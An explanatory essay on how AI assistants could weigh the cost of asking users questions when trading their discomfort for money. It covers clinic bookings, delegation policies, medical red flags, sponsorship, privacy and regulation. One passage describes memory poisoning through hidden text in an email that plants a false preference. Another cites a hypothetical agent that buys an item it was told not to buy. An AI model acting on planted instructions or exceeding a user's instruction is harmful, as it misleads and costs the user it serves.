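In the two-price example, an hour of moderate pain costs the user either €5 or €25, and one refusal raised the probability of the higher price to 80%. Suppose the clinic now offers €15 and provides lunch, so only the pain matters. If the assistant accepts, the user ends up €10 better off at the lower price and €10 worse off at the higher one. The expected value of accepting is

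0.2 × €10 − 0.8 × €10 = −€6.

Declining is worth zero, so an assistant that can't ask should decline. If the user's answer would reveal the price exactly, the assistant could accept when the price is €5 and decline otherwise. This would gain €10 a fifth of the time, or €2 on average, so the assistant should decline without asking if an interruption costs the user more than €2. If the chance of a €5 price were one half instead, accepting and declining would both be worth zero on average, and a perfect answer would be worth 0.5 × €10 = €5.

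Real answers are worth less than perfect ones because some are wrong. With an error rate of 20%, a question is worth €3 at even odds, but nothing if there is already an 80% chance that declining is right. In that case, a yes would only bring the odds back to even, where accepting gains nothing on average, so the assistant would do just as well to decline whatever the user said. The answer would still provide 0.18 bits of information, so a program designed only to reduce uncertainty might ask anyway.

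Asking two questions can be worthwhile even if asking only one isn't. Two yes answers would raise the probability of the lower price to 80%, which makes accepting worth €6. This would happen 16% of the time, so the pair of questions is worth about €0.96 if the errors are independent.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this rule into a program for language models. The model predicts how a user might reply to each candidate question, and the program calculates how much the replies would improve the final decision on average. It acts once no question would improve the decision by more than a fixed penalty for asking. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, although they had tuned the competing methods by hand. But it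 looks only one question ahead, so it would miss the value of asking twice in the example above.

*CAPTURE* (2026) proves a simpler version of the rule for decisions where every mistake is equally bad. Asking is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong without asking exceeds the burden of asking plus the error rate of the answers. In the example, the chance of being wrong without asking and the error rate are both 20%, so asking would not help even if it were no burden.

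The cost of an interruption is harder to estimate. If the user's time is worth €20 an hour, €2 equals six minutes, far longer than it takes to answer yes or no. But *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that people also need time to recover from a badly timed interruption, so a question that wakes the user could easily cost them more than €2.

### Larger losses and second chances

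If accepting correctly gains *G* and accepting wrongly loses *L*, the assistant should accept only when the probability of being wrong is below G/(G + L). Suppose another hour on the knee would ruin the following day for a user with the higher price, so that wrongly accepting loses €90 instead of €10. If the gain is €10 in both cases, the threshold falls from 50% to 10%.

A larger possible loss makes a question more valuable only if the assistant would otherwise have accepted. If the probability of the higher price is 5%, the assistant would accept, and the value of a perfect answer rises from €0.50 to €4.50 when the possible loss rises from €10 to €90. At even odds, the assistant would decline without asking, and a perfect answer is still worth €5. A single reply with a 20% error rate would be worth nothing at those odds, because the assistant would still decline after a yes, given the 20%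 chance of losing €90.

If the user can easily undo a decision, the assistant may not need to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes later corrections into account when calculating the value of a question. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the program often calculated that asking beforehand had no benefit. In a separate test on household tasks, it satisfied users' preferences 56% to 59% of the time, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied them 44% of the time and asked about five times as many. The program also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

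If the clinic lets patients switch back free of charge within an hour, the assistant could accept the €15 and tell the user at once, but this works only if the user sees the message in time. If the clinic immediately gives the early slot to someone else, accepting is final, so the assistant should be more certain before accepting. If the offer stays open until noon, the assistant can wait for the user to pick up their phone.

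It can also look for the answer in the meantime. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one person's attention and can search old records, ask, or do other work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user's messages contain the answer, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but if it fails, the second has only a 17% chance, so the assistant should soon stop searching and ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking earlier, because it can work while it waits. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

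### Old and conflicting answers

Estimates also go out of date. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that the knee changes enough to make the user's earlier answer worthless, which would return the odds to even. After *m* months, the probability of the higher price is

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9^m.

After six months, the probability that the estimate is correct has fallen from 80% to about 66%. The value of a perfect answer has risen from €2 to €3.40, and the value of a question with a 20% error rate has risen from nothing to about €1.40. The assistant should therefore ask again even if the user never mentions a change.

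A stored preference may also have been false from the start. In memory poisoning, someone plants false information in an agent's memory. For example, a clinic's email might contain hidden text stating that the patient is happy to wait in exchange for €5. *CAPTURE* is about distinguishing such entries from real changes in preference. Asking the user can help identify both.

If a user's minimum payment for the same discomfort is €10 one day and €25 another, the assistant should first check whether they were hungrier or in more pain the second time. If nothing explains the difference, it can still decide on many offers. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) distinguishes between possible and necessary outcomes. Accepting €30 is necessarily right here because it exceeds both minimums, while accepting €15 is only possibly right because it exceeds just the first.

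If the user's true price could be anywhere from €10 to €25 and the assistant can't ask about an offer in that range, it could minimize the largest possible regret. Accepting €15 would lose the user €10 if their true price were €25, while declining would lose them €5 if their price were €10, so the assistant should decline. It would start accepting at €17.50, the midpoint. This rule doesn't require probabilities, but a single careless answer that raised the top of the range to €100 would move the midpoint to €55.

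### Four ways to delegate

A user could have the assistant ask every time, act within limits they set, act on an exchange rate it has learned, or fall back on a population average. A simple model helps compare these options. Suppose offers for the later slot are equally likely to fall anywhere from €0 to €40, and the assistant's estimate of the user's price is off by *e* euros. The assistant decides wrongly only when the offer falls between its estimate and the true price. This happens with probability *e*/40 and loses the user *e*/2 euros on average, so the expected loss per offer is *e*²/80 euros, which quadruples when the error doubles.

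| Policy | Average loss per offer from wrong decisions | Questions per ten offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time, exact answers | €0 | 10 |
| Ask every time, answers typically off by €8 | €0.80 | 10 |
| Decline below €10, accept from €25, ask in between | €0 | about 4 |
| Learned exchange rate, typically off by €4 | €0.20 | 0 |
| Population average, true prices varying by €8 | €0.80 | 0 |

The row for limits assumes that the user's price lies between €10 and €25 and that they answer questions exactly. The last row assumes the spread of prices used earlier, with a standard deviation of €8.

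Asking every time works best for rare offers and for discomfort that depends on something the assistant can't observe, such as how the user's knee feels at the moment. If the user's answers vary by €8 for no good reason, asking every time loses as much as using the population average, and it also interrupts the user. If they vary because what the user wants has changed, asking every time is the only one of these policies that follows the change.

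Limits suit users who know what they would never accept but not exactly how they would trade discomfort against other things. They also make the assistant easier to check, since ordinary software can enforce a numerical limit. In the flight tests, setting a maximum price worked much better than asking for the "cheapest" flight. But users often set limits when they are comfortable, and may then misjudge what they will want when they are in pain, tired or hungry (the hot-cold empathy gap).

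A learned exchange rate makes the most sense for frequent, similar and minor decisions, such as whether to pay for faster food delivery. In the table, it beats the limits unless an interruption costs the user less than about €0.53. But the estimate has to be good. With only ten answers from the erratic user described earlier, the loss would be roughly €1.50 per offer, more than with the population average. Combining those answers with the average would reduce the loss to less than €0.60. Because personal weights are unstable, the assistant should also keep checking the rate.

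The population average works better when the user is new or can't be reached, and it doesn't require a stored profile. But its losses vary widely between users. For a user whose true price is €40, using an average of €18 would lose about €6 per offer.

### When discomfort should not have a price

All these calculations assume that a price covers everything that matters about a discomfort. But pain and fatigue can also be signs of illness, and a user who says that an hour of pain is worth €11 is probably thinking only about how unpleasant it is. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pain came from an illness in which an hour's delay would do €50,000 of harm, the expected harm would be €50, and the user's €11 would not include it because the user doesn't know about the danger.

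When pain is new, unexplained or quickly getting worse, an assistant should not use a stored price for it. A knee that has ached for years is different from one that has become hot and swollen overnight in someone with a fever, which could be a joint infection. The assistant also should not ask about money when a user reports chest pain or sudden, severe exhaustion. In all these cases, it should suggest that the user get medical advice, urgently if the symptoms call for it.

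Familiar hunger can also be dangerous. A missed meal can cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who has taken insulin, so that user needs a hard rule against missed meals. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may need the same rule, because an assistant that regularly offered them money to skip lunch could harm them even if they readily accepted.

Such rules also have drawbacks. An assistant that treated every ache as a possible emergency would be useless to someone with arthritis, who would soon learn to ignore it. It could instead ask whether the pain feels like their usual pain, and use its stored estimate of how much they mind that pain only if they say yes. Their answer may be wrong, so when the possible harm is serious, the assistant should respond to even a small chance that something is wrong.

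### Low offers and sponsored offers

A user with almost no money may accept €4 for an hour of severe pain. An assistant that refused on their behalf would spare them the pain but deprive them of €4 they may badly need. However, if a clinic offered later slots to whoever would accept the least money to wait, the poorest patients would do most of the waiting, including those in the most pain.

An assistant can help such a user without overruling them by trying to get more than their indifference point, which is the worst deal they should accept. If the clinic learned that one patient would wait for €4, it could offer €4.50 instead of €15 and keep almost all of the benefit. The assistant should therefore keep the indifference point secret, and could mention that the clinic usually pays €15. Users could also set a minimum for the assistant to hold out for.

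Sponsorship creates a different conflict of interest. If the assistant's developer earned €3 whenever a user took the later slot, it would profit from setting the user's price too low. ChatGPT already shows ads on its Free and Go plans. According to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenAI chooses them by current topic, general location and device type, and uses past activity only if the user opts in. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and says they don't influence them.

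Labels help less when an assistant makes the booking itself, because the user may never see the alternatives. Developers could test for bias by showing the assistant the same offer with and without a commission and checking that the switching point stays the same. They should also vary the seller's description, which swayed the models in the hotel study.

### The privacy of a pain profile

An assistant that follows the earlier advice would record how much pain the user was in, when they had last eaten and the least money they would accept. These records would help it make better decisions, but they would also help an insurer, an employer or a clinic that wanted to pay less. Records of missed meals could also reveal that the user was fasting for religious reasons.

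*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to this kind of risk. In the experiment, 610 people could earn more by sharing personal data with an AI shopping assistant, but the data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. When people knew the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant, about as many as when the threat was a random surcharge instead. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak put off significantly more people than the surcharge did.

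Vague assurances about privacy may discourage people from using an assistant that would help them. It would be better to tell users exactly what the assistant stores, who can read it and when it will be deleted. The assistant could also store less data. A limit such as "decline below €18 this week" reveals much less than a month of pain ratings and can stay on the user's phone.

### What current assistants do

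OpenAI launched a feature in the United States in July 2026 that connects ChatGPT to medical records and Apple Health. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT asks for permission before using this information unless the user chooses "always allow". It may also ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions. OpenAI warns that records can be out of date, for example when they list a medication the user no longer takes.

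ChatGPT can turn health conversations into memories that personalize later chats. It could presumably save a remark such as "I'd need €18 to wait with this knee", although OpenAI doesn't describe any feature that stores a price for discomfort. Users can delete memories or turn memory off.

In July, OpenAI said it would not train its foundation models on conversations that used connected health data, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still rules out training on the synced records, but it allows OpenAI to use conversations that refer to them to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. Someone who agreed to share their data in July may want to check those settings again.

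Shopping agents have clearer rules on confirmation. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* offers two modes: the user either approves each purchase or approves a set of constraints within which the agent can buy. The standard recommends that this second kind of permission expire as soon as the task allows, and it requires ordinary code, not a language model, to check the constraints. The same design would suit an assistant with permission to move today's appointment for at least €25. Shopify took the more cautious approach in October 2026, when it began letting agents prepare purchases with a checkout that the buyer controls, as EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026) reports.

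These protections still leave gaps between the user's instruction and the payment. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service could all have accurate records, yet none of those records would link the charge to the instruction. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, argues that payment systems are still designed on the assumption that a person is present at the checkout. With a clinic booking, the missing evidence might be that the user had agreed to wait in exchange for €25 but not for €15.

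### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and its rules depend largely on what a product is meant to do. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) cites a law that excludes from medical devices any software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. Booking appointments and ordering meals would probably not make an assistant a medical device either.

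That could change if the assistant interpreted data from a watch. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) lists the conditions under which wearables that estimate measures such as heart rate variability or blood pressure count as wellness products. For example, they must not prompt specific clinical action or be intended to diagnose a disease. An assistant that told a tired user they probably had an infection could therefore come under device rules, while one that ignored the tiredness would not. A general suggestion to seek medical advice seems less likely to cause problems than a diagnosis, but the guidance doesn't specifically address AI products. It also isn't legally binding, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

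In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. It had received hundreds by November (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026), and the paper is not yet a rule. Under the proposed framework, the FDA would consider how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants it refined. An assistant that moves appointments without asking would act very independently, but most of its errors would be minor.

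US privacy law protects health data unevenly. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes. Washington and Nevada have laws that protect some consumer health data. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026 that is not yet law, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It defines such agents as having limited authority that the user can revoke.

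In the European Union, whether the Medical Device Regulation applies to software also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, and the regulation's recitals exclude software for lifestyle and well-being. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a pain profile would almost certainly count as health data, which a company may process only with the user's explicit consent or under another specific exception.

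Both jurisdictions also restrict manipulation. The main federal protection in the United States is the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The EU has similar consumer rules, and since February 2025 its AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems. The ban covers systems that use deceptive techniques or exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

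Persuading one user to wait an hour with a sore knee for €4 would probably not meet that standard, but a system that repeatedly steered poor patients with severe arthritis into long waits might. Many sponsored or badly priced bookings would cause too little harm for the ban to apply, so users would have to rely on ordinary consumer law and the limits they had set.
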